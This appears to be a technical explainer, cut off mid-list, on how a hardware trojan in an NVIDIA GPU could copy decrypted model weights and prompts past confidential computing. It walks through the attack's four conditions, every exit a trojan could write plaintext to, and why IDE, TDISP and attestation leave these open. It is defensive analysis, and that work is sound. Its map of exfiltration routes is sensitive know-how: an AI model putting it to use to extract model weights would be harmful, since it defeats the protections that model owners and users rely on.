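# Hardware trojans in GPUs that copy decrypted model data past confidential computing

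## What GPU confidential computing protects and whom it trusts

GPU confidential computing is an operating mode of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. In this mode, the GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with its host server and blocks the server from accessing the GPU's memory and most of its control registers. Cloud customers use the mode to run models on machines owned by somebody else. It should prevent the machine's owner from reading the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), users' prompts, or the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while answering a prompt).

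The GPU itself provides this protection by decrypting incoming data, keeping the decrypted data in its own memory and encrypting what it sends out. A customer who turns on confidential computing therefore relies on the chip and the company that made it instead of the cloud operator. A hardware trojan, which is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture, would be inside the hardware the customer trusts. If a trojan copied decrypted data into memory that the server can read, ordinary malicious software on the server could collect the data and send it out, even though the encryption still worked.

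*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes three parties in a typical deployment: the model owner, the owner of the input data, and the service provider whose machines run the model. The two owners want secrecy without having to trust anyone else, and the provider wants to be able to assure them that it cannot see the model or the data. The paper also cites a RAND report on securing model weights, which defines five security levels and strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for the top two. Those levels cover attackers up to the most capable nation-states. Such attackers are also the most likely to gain access to a chip during design or manufacture, so trojans are a particular concern for the users who most need confidential computing.

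### Why a confidential virtual machine is not enough

Confidential computing began on the main processor. The processor hides the private memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) from the host, which is all the server software outside the CVM, including the hypervisor (the program that creates and runs virtual machines). Confidential computing treats the host as hostile. Intel sells CVM support as TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain that the processor gives each CVM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts all data written to the CVM's private memory. An administrator who copies the contents of the memory chips therefore gets only encrypted data.

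The trust boundary encloses the components that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For a CVM, these are the processor and the CVM's private memory. Devices are outside the boundary. They usually read and write system memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the processor copying each byte, but the processor blocks all device access to private memory. This causes little difficulty for disks and network cards, because software in the CVM encrypts the data first and the device never needs to decrypt it.

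When a GPU runs a trained model on new input, which is called inference, it mostly multiplies matrices of weights by matrices of activations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this computation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but in 2025 they judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. NVIDIA states in its early-access post on the H100 that the compute engines run plaintext code on plaintext data. The high-bandwidth memory that holds this data is in the same package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted because, it says, everyday physical attack tools cannot get at it.

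A CVM's protection does not extend to an ordinary GPU attached to it. Gu and colleagues note that outside confidential mode, a host administrator can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory through address windows that the GPU opens on PCIe, the connection between a GPU and its host. They also cite earlier work that reconstructed deep learning models by snooping on the memory and PCIe buses. The processor's encryption of the CVM's memory prevents neither attack, because the data has already left that memory.

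### The path of one tensor

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential mode and is still the one outside researchers have examined most closely. A single tensor, an array of numbers that a model works on, can illustrate what the mode does. The example here is a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, which takes up about 34 megabytes.

Before the tensor can move, the GPU has to boot in confidential mode. During boot, its firmware wipes the GPU's state and memory and sets up a hardware firewall. Most of the GPU's memory becomes the Compute Protected Region (CPR), which holds plaintext and is closed to the host. The host can still access the small remainder. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on the registers by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned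 zero, but 1,042 fields still returned a value. NVIDIA has published no description of what those fields do, and the researchers asked for one. Because the test covered only what the host can read from the GPU, it doesn't show what the GPU could write outwards.

Next, the NVIDIA driver starts inside the CVM and performs a Diffie-Hellman exchange with firmware on the GPU. This lets the two establish a shared secret over a connection that others can watch, without sending the secret itself. They derive the session keys from that secret. Gu and colleagues count 32 keys for copying data alone, because each of eight logical copy engines has separate keys for each direction and for ordinary programs and system software. The keys last only until the GPU is reset or the CVM shuts down. Before customer programs may start, the driver also obtains an attestation, a signed report by which the GPU proves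 its identity and the firmware and settings it runs.

The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. It takes a key, an initialization vector (a 96-bit number that changes with every message) and a plaintext, and it produces a ciphertext and an authentication tag:

(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(key, vector, plaintext)

The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. If the host has altered even one bit in transit, the tags differ and the transfer fails with an error. Without this check, a wrong weight might enter the model unnoticed. Because the vector changes, the same tensor sent twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. The changing vector also prevents replay, since each end keeps its own count. If the host resends an old message, the receiver checks it against a newer vector and rejects it. The scheme weakens if the same key and vector ever encrypt two different messages. Nertney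 and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that NVIDIA's software replaces the key when the vectors run out.

With the keys in place, the tensor makes its trip:

1. It starts in the CVM's private memory. Software in the CVM encrypts it with the session key for the host-to-GPU direction and writes the ciphertext into the bounce buffer, an area of shared system memory, readable by the host, through which the CVM and the GPU pass data. The host can copy the contents but has no key for them.
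2. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe. Copy engines are the GPU units that move data by DMA and encrypt whatever leaves the CPR. On the way in, the engine checks the tag, decrypts the tensor and places the plaintext in the CPR.
3. The compute engines multiply the tensor by the activations. Weights, activations and results all lie in the CPR as plaintext, and the work runs at the GPU's normal speed. Once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, the hardware confines it there: any attempt to reach memory outside the region causes a fault.
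4. When the CVM needs a result, a copy engine encrypts it with the key for the GPU-to-host direction and writes it to the bounce buffer. Software in the CVM checks the tag and decrypts the result in private memory.

The evidence for this path is NVIDIA's own description, written by Nertney and Mandakolathur, and outside observations that fit it but do not cover all of it. In the open-source parts of NVIDIA's software, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University saw bulk data encrypted before it reached shared memory. But customers' weights and data travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and the part of CUDA that moves them is closed-source. The researchers saw that part fetch the copy engines' keys for both directions, and they call the rest of their account of it "reasoned speculation".

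In the early-access release, the processor could encrypt roughly four gigabytes a second, so the example tensor would take about eight milliseconds to transfer, and enough weights to fill the H100's 80 gigabytes would take about twenty seconds. The weights can then stay in the CPR in plaintext for as long as the model serves requests, which may be weeks, because encryption covers data only as it moves to and from the GPU. Newer arrangements that encrypt the PCIe link itself remove the need for the bounce buffer, but the data is still decrypted inside the GPU.

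Secrecy in this design depends on controlling how data leaves the compute protected region (CPR) of GPU memory. Compute engines cannot write outside the CPR, and copy engines can do so only through encryption hardware. The H100's designers wrote that with this arrangement "no data leak is possible". That claim is reasonable for a chip built as designed, because a buggy or even malicious program on the compute engines would trigger a fault if it tried to write outside the CPR. But circuits on the GPU perform both the confinement and the encryption, so the claim holds for a given chip only if those circuits match the design.

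Whether other makers offer comparable modes is harder to establish. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's as the first commercial one for GPUs, and they cite research on confidential computing for other kinds of accelerator, where researchers had more freedom to change the hardware. When AMD (2026) launched its Instinct MI400 Series GPUs in July, it advertised "advanced security", a phrase too general to show whether the host can read the GPU's memory. For accelerators without a confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback in which the processor or hypervisor lets only the protected environment reach the device. They warn that this is not fully secure, because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The buyer of any accelerator that decrypts data internally also has to consider whether its circuits can be trusted with that data.

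### What the threat model leaves out

A threat model lists the attacks that a design is meant to withstand. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's covers software attacks, basic physical attacks, cryptographic attacks, and attempts to roll software or data back to an older state or to replay old data. Recording PCIe traffic with a device plugged in between the GPU and the server counts as a basic physical attack. The threat model excludes denial of service, since whoever controls the power can always switch the machine off. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring.

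Neither list names tampering during design or manufacture. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors offer ways to detect modification during shipping, but by then the chip has already been made. They describe security as a chain in which each layer depends on the one below it, down to a root that the customer assumes is trustworthy. In the GPU, that root is in the silicon. The hardware checks the firmware's signature during boot and would reject firmware that an attacker has altered, but no lower layer exists to detect changes to the hardware itself.

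NVIDIA's lists do not mention attacks during chip manufacturing, but the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that defines the field, addresses them directly. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) places them generally out of scope, along with attacks at the moment when the maker generates or injects a device's keys. It counts "gross" supply-chain changes, such as an extra debugging port, as in scope. A subtle change to the chip's own logic therefore falls outside the model, though a crude alteration might fall within it. NVIDIA says its goals for the mode align with the consortium's charter, so it seems fair to read the gap in its lists as the same exclusion.

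The consortium also says it aims to make attacks uneconomic, and it concedes that nation-states may judge the economics differently. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), explicitly places threats from manufacturers and their supply chains outside what confidential computing covers. These include threats from the foundries that fabricate chips and from state-level attackers who can coerce suppliers. ANSSI writes mainly about processors, but its reasoning also applies to a GPU that isolates plaintext. A confidential GPU works only alongside a processor that supports CVMs, so it adds a second large chip that must be sound.

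*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers extending the threat model to include the factory, but calls this the less likely option because it would require new designs for trusted execution environments (TEEs), the general term for protected spaces such as CVMs. Attestation does not close the gap either, because it cannot by itself guarantee that a system has no backdoor, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) acknowledges.

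Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closest to describing this problem. They list the risk that a component arrives from its vendor with malicious functions in it, and they observe that any flaw an accelerator's confidential mode might have by accident could also be planted. For risks of this kind, they generally advise watching for public disclosures and installing patches promptly, and for the most sensitive models, employing experts to look for undisclosed flaws. Prompt patching does little against a circuit that nobody has found. Even for a known circuit, a patch cannot remove it, though it may be able to stop the chip from using it.

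### The four conditions of the attack

A hardware trojan differs from malicious firmware, which signature checks can stop, and from a listening device on the PCIe bus, which sees only ciphertext. It also differs from an honest design error, because somebody chose what it does. The attack here is hypothetical. It supposes a trojan in the GPU that writes decrypted tensors into memory the host can read, and a collector, meaning compromised host software that reads what the trojan has written and exports it. Four conditions have to hold at once:

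1. The trojan can reach plaintext. The CPR is full of it whenever a model is loaded, and so are the circuits that read and write the CPR.
2. The trojan has a write path that skips encryption. In a sound H100, data leaves the CPR for the host only by way of encryption hardware, so the trojan must get round that hardware or disable it.
3. The data lands where the host can read it.
4. The host can send the data out, which it can do over any network connection of its own that nobody restricts or inspects.

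This attack fails if any one of the four conditions is removed, although a trojan might still do other damage, such as corrupting results. A proposed defence can therefore be tested by checking whether it removes at least one of them. A defence that removes none won't stop this attack, but it may still help against others.

NVIDIA has considered a misbehaving GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write of "a malicious GPU" that might try to get into a CVM's memory, and they rely on the IOMMU to stop it. The IOMMU is a processor-side unit that decides which memory addresses a device may reach. In a confidential setup, it lets the GPU into only the CVM pages that the CVM has marked as shared. This protects private memory from the GPU, but the trojan would copy the data to shared memory, because the host cannot read private memory. The GPU must have permission to write to shared memory for the bounce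 buffer to work.

How much a customer loses depends on which parts of the system an attacker controls.

| Condition | Hostile host, sound GPU | Trojaned GPU, honest host | Trojaned GPU, hostile host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan reaches plaintext | No trojan | Yes | Yes |
| A write path skips encryption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintext lands where the host can read it | No, ciphertext only | Yes | Yes |
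| The host collects and exports it | Exports ciphertext | No collector | Yes |

The mode was built to protect against a hostile host when the GPU is sound. In that case the collector gains little, because it can copy every byte of the bounce buffer without obtaining the weights. Gu and colleagues found that some details about commands between the driver and the GPU are sent unencrypted, and that the duration of some transfers reveals their size. These leaks reveal something about what the GPU is doing, but far less than a copy of the model would. A breach of the CVM would be far worse, since the CVM handles the plaintext and controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues list many published attacks on both Intel's and AMD's versions, and ANSSI says confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. An attacker who can break the CVM doesn't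 need a trojan, so the trojan matters most to customers whose CVM remains secure.

If the GPU has a trojan but the host is honest, plaintext still leaves the protected region and stays in shared memory until something overwrites it. Nobody collects it, which may somewhat reassure a customer who knows the operator and has good reason to think its servers are clean. But that customer is relying on the operator's honesty and competence, which they turned on confidential computing to avoid. Anyone who later breaks into the server could also collect the plaintext, because the trojan is already copying it out.

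A trojaned GPU and a hostile host can together extract the model without stealing a key, breaking AES-GCM or compromising the CVM. The GPU copies the decrypted model data into memory that it is allowed to write to and the host is able to read. Changing a chip's circuits requires access to its design or manufacture, which few attackers have. The collector on the host needs only administrator's rights, which confidential computing already assumes a hostile host has. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in getting the trojan into the chip and getting its data past any controls on the GPU's output.

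## Tracing where plaintext could leave a trojaned GPU

A trojan that has reached plaintext still needs somewhere to write it. A GPU can write to several places that the host can read. Anyone judging a deployment can list these places and ask, for each one, what determines whether a GPU write arrives there and what stops that write from carrying plaintext.

The processor and the host's software control many of the destinations for data leaving the GPU, but they don't check whether the bytes they pass along are encrypted. The GPU does the encrypting. If the GPU alone enforces the rule against plaintext at an exit, that rule gives no protection against a trojan in the same GPU.

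NVIDIA's systems have the following exits, though not every system has all of them:

1. The bounce buffer. The GPU must be able to write here, because this is how results get back to the CVM, and the host can read all of it.
2. Other host memory that the hypervisor has mapped for the GPU. The IOMMU passes the GPU's writes to whatever addresses the hypervisor has entered in its tables.
3. The unprotected part of GPU memory. This is the small remainder outside the CPR, which the host can read through the GPU's address windows on PCIe.
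4. GPU registers and management interfaces. The host can still read some control registers in confidential mode, and a management controller on the server's motherboard can ask the GPU for health data.
5. Other devices on PCIe, such as network cards and other GPUs. The host's PCIe switches and IOMMU determine whether a write gets to them.
6. Other GPUs on NVLink. Each has its own unprotected memory, which its peers can write and the host can read.
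7. The memory of a CPU on NVLink. In systems where NVLink connects the GPU to the CPU, ordinary host memory is at the far end of the link.

The GPU should keep plaintext out of every one of these exits. The driver in the CVM verifies the authentication tag on each encrypted message it expects, so plaintext sent in place of such a message would fail this check. But the driver has no reason to examine other memory, and none of the published designs includes a component outside the GPU that checks whether the GPU's writes are ciphertext.

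### What a sound H100 writes to shared memory

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, and that the bounce buffer contains only encrypted data. Gu and colleagues tested how far this holds for an untampered H100. They ran a CVM on a server with AMD processors and gave it one of the server's eight GPUs. They controlled both the CVM and the hypervisor, so they could change NVIDIA's open-source drivers inside the CVM to record transfers, and could also read shared memory from the hypervisor, as an attacker would.

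Researchers identified six paths by which the confidential virtual machine (CVM) and the GPU exchange data. Several use semaphores, small values in memory that one side changes to signal to the other that a task has finished.

| Path | What the system protects | What the host can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | Contents of commands and replies | Queue headers, read and write pointers, memory addresses |
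| Memory transfers through the system processor | Contents | Transfer sizes, through timing |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Moving pages between CPU and GPU memory | Commands and page contents | Queue pointers and semaphores of the channel that sets up the others |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Commands against alteration, by signature | The commands themselves and the completion semaphores |
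| CUDA, which carries weights and prompts | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

On the command path, the researchers captured the traffic and decoded it with a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. They found that the plaintext header can reveal a command's type with high accuracy when the command fills more than one queue slot. A hostile host could also change the pointers, which might make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands. On the second path, the researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell them apart without decrypting anything.

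These leaks come from the system's design and are not evidence of a trojan. Several follow from how NVIDIA built the hardware and driver. The GPU's secure processor, the engine that sends the unprotected semaphores, has hardware for decryption but none for encryption, and the driver derives no key for messages in that direction, so other H100s with the same drivers should behave the same way. None of the exposed fields contains weights, prompts or activations. In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it". They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and hiding the timing differences.

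When the secure processor writes a semaphore, an unencrypted value travels from the GPU to memory that the host can read, and the PCIe link, the IOMMU and the main processor all let it through. So nothing outside the GPU would reject a trojan's write just because it was plaintext. Even a GPU without a trojan puts some plaintext in shared memory, so a search for any unencrypted bytes would raise an alarm every time.

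The six-path tests cannot show that the researchers' GPU was free of trojans. The tests followed traffic that NVIDIA's drivers start or expect, and read buffers that those drivers had set up, but a trojan could write without involving the driver. The researchers also could not confirm that the CUDA path, which carries the data a thief would want most, was protected.

### Which destinations the IOMMU controls

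The IOMMU is the most obvious candidate for a check outside the GPU, since every DMA write from the GPU to system memory over PCIe should pass through it. The IOMMU looks up the address the GPU sends with each write in its tables, and either translates it to a location in memory or refuses the write. The hypervisor normally fills in those tables.

TDX and SEV-SNP keep the GPU out of the CVM's private memory, so the hypervisor cannot lift this restriction. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the combined controls keep one tenant's GPU away from other tenants.

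Both protections are useful, but neither stops a trojan from writing to memory that belongs to the host. Suppose a server has 1,024 gigabytes of memory and runs one CVM with 64 gigabytes, the size Gu and colleagues used. The hypervisor decides how much of the other 960 gigabytes the GPU may write to, so a hostile hypervisor can map as much as its collector needs.

Confidential computing assumes that the host is hostile. An honest hypervisor would map only the pages that the GPU's driver uses, but a customer who relies on this is trusting the cloud operator again. Logging doesn't help much either, because an IOMMU reports refused writes to the software that manages it, which in this attack is the compromised host.

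If a trusted party controlled the IOMMU, it could block every path out through host memory except the bounce buffer, which must stay open because the CVM receives its results through it. The IOMMU therefore can't stop a trojaned GPU from writing plaintext where the host can read it.

### Exits on the GPU itself

The third exit is the unprotected part of GPU memory, where the trojan writes plaintext for the host to read. A diagram of data crossing from the GPU to the host can omit this exit because the trojan's write never leaves the GPU. The IOMMU controls devices' access to system memory, so it does not restrict the processor's reads of memory on a device.

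The copy engines are supposed to keep plaintext out of unprotected memory by encrypting whatever leaves the CPR. But according to Gu and colleagues, they are also allowed to copy plaintext within the CPR or within unprotected memory. Even a sound GPU therefore makes unencrypted copies in normal operation, and secrecy depends on the chip correctly tracking which memory is protected. The tracking circuits, the copy engines and the firewall around the CPR are all on the same chip. The unprotected area is small, which limits how much it can hold at once but not how much could pass through it over weeks of operation.

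Registers offer a much narrower way out. In the six-path tests, the fault pointer reaches the host through registers that NVIDIA originally used to count memory accesses. So even in confidential mode, the GPU passes live values to the host through registers, which is necessary for managing the machine.

Plaintext might also leave through the motherboard's management controller, which has its own network connection that controls on the host's main connection might not cover. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that in confidential mode the GPU locks every management path that could reach customer data and limits the rest to anonymous health information. It also disables JTAG, a standard interface for debugging chips, and the performance counters that programmers use to study their code. All of these locks are inside the GPU, so a trojaned GPU might not enforce them. Such narrow exits would suit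 stealing a short secret better than stealing a large model's weights, but a complete list of exits should include them.

### Other devices on PCIe

Devices can send data to each other over PCIe without passing it through system memory. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA, for example, lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for driver 580 list this feature as incompatible with confidential computing. According to the same notes, the mode for using several Hopper GPUs together lets them exchange data only over NVLink, not directly over PCIe.

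These limits apply to the customer's programs, which have to use NVIDIA's driver and libraries, but a trojan in the GPU's circuits doesn't need the driver's support. Whether its write reaches another device depends on the PCIe switches and the IOMMU. A PCIe switch can pass traffic directly between two devices below it, bypassing the IOMMU. The host can configure the switch to send all traffic up to the processor, but whoever controls the host in this attack has no reason to do so.

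The network card is the first peer to check, because it usually belongs to the host and exists to send data off the machine. Other GPUs also matter, depending on who controls them. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers deployments that run containers inside CVMs, requires all GPUs on a host to be assigned to one CVM. But the driver 580 notes announce support for several CVMs on one server, each with its own GPU. On such a server, another GPU may belong to a different customer, possibly one who works with the attacker.

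### NVLink and its encryption

NVLink raises the same questions, and it carries data faster. A large Hopper server has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic, and each GPU connects to all four switches. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single CVM. The mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs in plaintext. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance, and that attestation now covered the switches as well as the GPUs.

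Unencrypted NVLink extends the trust boundary to the switches and wires, because they carry plaintext. A trojan in a switch could copy weights or activations in transit even if no GPU is compromised. Attesting the switches is a sensible response to altered firmware, but attestation has the same difficulty detecting a trojan in a switch's circuits as in a GPU's.

A trojaned GPU can also write to its peers. If it writes plaintext into an untrojaned peer's CPR, that peer's firewall keeps the host from reading it. The rest of the peer's memory is unprotected, and Gu and colleagues explain that it can serve as a staging area between GPUs. The sender encrypts its data and writes it there, and the receiver copies it and decrypts it into its own CPR. A trojaned sender could skip the encryption, and the host could then read the plaintext from the peer, even though the peer works as designed. On an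 eight-GPU server, one trojaned GPU might use the unprotected memory of any of the other seven.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption hardware in NVLink. Replies in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* explain that this hardware encrypts and decrypts at close to the link's full speed, so the performance objection no longer applies. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but driver 580, released that month, still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM. A user later reported in the forum thread that encrypted NVLink was working on eight-GPU systems with driver 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed encrypted NVLink as a feature of two Blackwell server platforms, the HGX B200 and HGX B300.

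This encryption defeats someone who taps the links. It may also keep plaintext from the switches, depending on where the hardware decrypts the data, but Nertney and Mandakolathur write only that the NVLink "pathway" is encrypted. The encryption does much less against a trojaned GPU, because the sending GPU encrypts the data itself.

Encrypting the links between GPUs doesn't limit what a trojaned GPU receives. If a customer splits a model evenly across eight GPUs, each holds about an eighth of the weights. To do its share of the work, each GPU also needs activations from the others, which it must process in plaintext even if they arrive over encrypted links. One trojaned chip in the group could expose about an eighth of the weights and much of what users type.

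In some systems, NVLink also connects the GPU to the CPU. NVIDIA calls this connection NVLink-C2C and uses it in its newest rack-scale system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. A trojaned GPU could use this link to write plaintext to host memory without going through PCIe. The CPU's own access controls have to keep the GPU out of private memory, as the IOMMU does in other systems.

The change also makes the CPU's check on the GPU less independent. In the Hopper and Blackwell configurations that NVIDIA supports for confidential computing, Intel or AMD designs the CPU that keeps the GPU out of private memory. An attacker who has corrupted the GPU's design would have to corrupt a second company's design to defeat that check. NVIDIA designs both the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU, so a compromise of its design organisation could affect both chips. That does not make such a compromise likely, but an assessment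 should not count the two chips as fully independent safeguards.

### Why link encryption leaves the exits open

People who hear about this attack often reply that newer systems encrypt the connection between the GPU and the processor. On PCIe, the standard for this is IDE. Following one write across an encrypted link shows what it does:

1. The trojan issues a write that contains part of a plaintext tensor.
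2. The GPU's PCIe port encrypts the packet, because IDE encrypts whatever the GPU sends over the protected connection.
3. The wire carries ciphertext. A recording device between the GPU and the processor learns nothing useful.
4. The processor's PCIe port decrypts the packet and recovers the bytes that the GPU put in.
5. The IOMMU checks the address. If the address belongs to memory that the host can read and the GPU may write to, the plaintext tensor lands there.

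IDE protects data on the link, and that protection ends at the processor. This holds even with a PCIe switch in between, as long as the switch forwards encrypted packets without decrypting them, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say it should. IDE prevents an attacker from reading data with a recording device on the bus, but it removes none of the four conditions the trojan needs, because the trojan's data enters the encrypted link at one trusted end and leaves it at the other.

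Link encryption (IDE) can make it harder to detect a trojan by inspecting PCIe traffic. With a bounce buffer and no IDE, a defender who attaches a bus analyser to the link sees ciphertext for ordinary tensors, and would see plaintext if a trojan sent it. With IDE on, the defender sees ciphertext in both cases and can only inspect what the GPU sends at one end of the link. Buyers should know about this tradeoff, but it isn't a reason to refuse IDE, since attackers can use bus analysers too.

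VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "encrypts every bus" across its 72 GPUs, its 36 CPUs and the NVLink network between them. This broader encryption protects the data from anything on a bus, but still not from a trojan inside a GPU, where the data is already plaintext.

### What TDISP changes

IDE is usually mentioned with TDISP, which has a different purpose. TDISP lets the CVM admit the GPU, which may then read and write private memory directly.

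In the admission process Gu and colleagues describe, the host first contacts a security manager inside the GPU. A trusted security manager on the processor's side then checks the GPU's identity and measurements (cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and configuration) against its policy. It passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision. After admission, the GPU's encrypted packets carry a T-bit, which marks them as part of trusted communication. On Intel systems, the trusted TDX module, rather than the hypervisor, manages how the GPU's requests to private memory are translated, and the IOMMU enforces those mappings. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, keeps a secure table of devices and their security attributes in the IOMMU.

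If the GPU is sound, TDISP improves on bounce buffers. Bounce buffers require programmers to work out which data needs encryption, and Gu and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of leaving some of it unprotected. The exposed queue pointers and semaphores are examples. TDISP gives the GPU direct access to private memory, which removes much of the software where such mistakes can happen.

TDISP increases the damage a trojaned GPU could do. A GPU that works through a bounce buffer receives only what the CVM sends it, such as weights, prompts and programs. A GPU admitted through TDISP may also be able to read other parts of the CVM's private memory that the mappings expose. These could include the key that unlocks the stored weights, passwords for other services, or user requests that the model has not yet started to answer. The GPU could also overwrite data or program code in that memory.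 The customer could then no longer assume that the CVM and its software remain secure when the GPU is compromised.

TDISP might still close the exits through host memory if it confined an admitted GPU to private pages, because the host could not read any plaintext a trojan wrote there. Published descriptions do not establish that TDISP confines the GPU this way. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that TDISP removes the need for bounce buffers, but a GPU that no longer needs shared memory may still be allowed to use it. Gu and colleagues describe the access to private memory that a GPU gains on admission, and mention no rule that takes away its access to shared memory. The CVM will usually keep some shared pages anyway, for disks and network cards that it has not admitted.

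Whether a trojaned GPU can send plaintext out through host memory depends on the specifications for Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, and on how a given server implements them. A buyer should ask the processor's maker whether a packet that carries the T-bit can reach a shared page or other memory belonging to the host, and whether the processor still accepts packets without the T-bit from an admitted GPU, under mappings that the hypervisor controls. Until the maker answers no to both, it is safest to assume that plaintext can leave this way. Even then, plaintext might leave through the unprotected part of the GPU's own memory, which has to be checked separately because writes there do not go through the processor.

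### Which exits each configuration leaves open

TDISP appears more in NVIDIA's documents than in working systems. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one passage as an alternative for Blackwell with compatible processors and software, and in another as something for "the future". The release notes for driver 580 list only bounce buffers, and Gu and colleagues report the same of driver 590 for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and more TDISP-related work is planned for later versions.

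NVIDIA's performance tests from July 2026 ran on eight-GPU Blackwell hardware with driver 595, and NVIDIA mentions reduced bandwidth for encrypted transfers between the CPU and the GPU. It doesn't say whether TDISP was in use, but the host ran Linux 6.17 and the CVM ran Linux 6.8, both older than the version that introduced the basic support. Unless somebody had added that support to the older versions, this system probably used bounce buffers too. A customer assessing a Blackwell server in late 2026 should assume that it also uses them unless the operator can show otherwise.

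NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that Vera Rubin, a newer platform, was ramping into full production. NVIDIA's product page for confidential computing describes the NVL72 as a single security domain that spans all the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects in the rack. That description leaves unclear which memory the host can read and which chip checks whether each write is allowed, so the last row of the table is less certain than the others.

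| Configuration | Status in late 2026 | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU | Exits to treat as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Available | Bounce buffer over PCIe | Not supported | Bounce buffer, other mapped host memory, unprotected GPU memory, registers, PCIe peers |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Available for eight GPUs in one CVM | Bounce buffer over PCIe | Unencrypted NVLink | The same, plus unprotected memory on seven other GPUs; switches also carry plaintext |
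| Blackwell with bounce buffers | Available for up to eight GPUs in one CVM | Bounce buffer over PCIe | Encrypted NVLink | The same as for one Hopper GPU, plus unprotected memory on the other GPUs |
| Blackwell with TDISP | Documented; driver 590 did not support it | Direct access to private memory over IDE | Encrypted NVLink | Exits on the GPU and its peers; host memory until the processor's maker rules it out; the GPU may also read CVM private memory |
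| Vera Rubin NVL72 | In production | NVLink-C2C | Encrypted NVLink across 72 GPUs | Host-readable CPU memory and any unprotected GPU memory, until NVIDIA documents what blocks them |

Newer GPU generations improve protection against outsiders far more than protection against the GPU itself. Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic that Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves in plaintext, and TDISP moves much of the encryption work out of software in the CVM. Neither change makes a component outside the GPU check that what leaves it is ciphertext, so upgrading to a newer generation does not address this attack.

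Who runs the host can matter more than the GPU generation. NVIDIA now also offers Confidential Bare Metal, in which a model's owner operates a dedicated machine and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. A trojan in that machine's GPU could still write plaintext to host memory, but an attacker would have to compromise the owner's host software before collecting it.

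## Checking what attestation says about the chip

NVIDIA provides attestation for customers who want to check a GPU before sending it a model. It describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Attestation gives good grounds for believing that the GPU is authentic. It also supports the claim that the firmware and settings are unmodified, but it does not measure the chip's circuits.

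### How a customer verifies an NVIDIA GPU

Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that every H100 leaves production with a unique private key burned into its fuses, and that NVIDIA's certificate authority issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to that chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use the private key, and nobody can change it later. Unless somebody has extracted the key, a device that signs with it must be the chip that NVIDIA certified.

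Secure boot, which rejects firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, runs before the customer makes any request. Gu and colleagues inferred the order of the checks from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post and the driver's source code. Permanent code on the GPU checks the firmware of the first security processor, and on some boards a separate Microchip controller also checks it. The driver then supplies two more firmware images through system memory that the host can alter. The security processor checks the signature on one image, which then runs and checks the other. A successful boot shows that NVIDIA signed the firmware the GPU loaded. The Microchip controller, the only checker outside the GPU, also checks only firmware.

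During boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the key to sign reports. Changing the measured firmware would therefore change the key.

The customer's verifier, which may run inside the CVM or as a remote service, then works through these steps:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up through the authority that certified the chip and the chip's model to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one. A pass shows that the attestation key belongs to a chip NVIDIA certified as its own.
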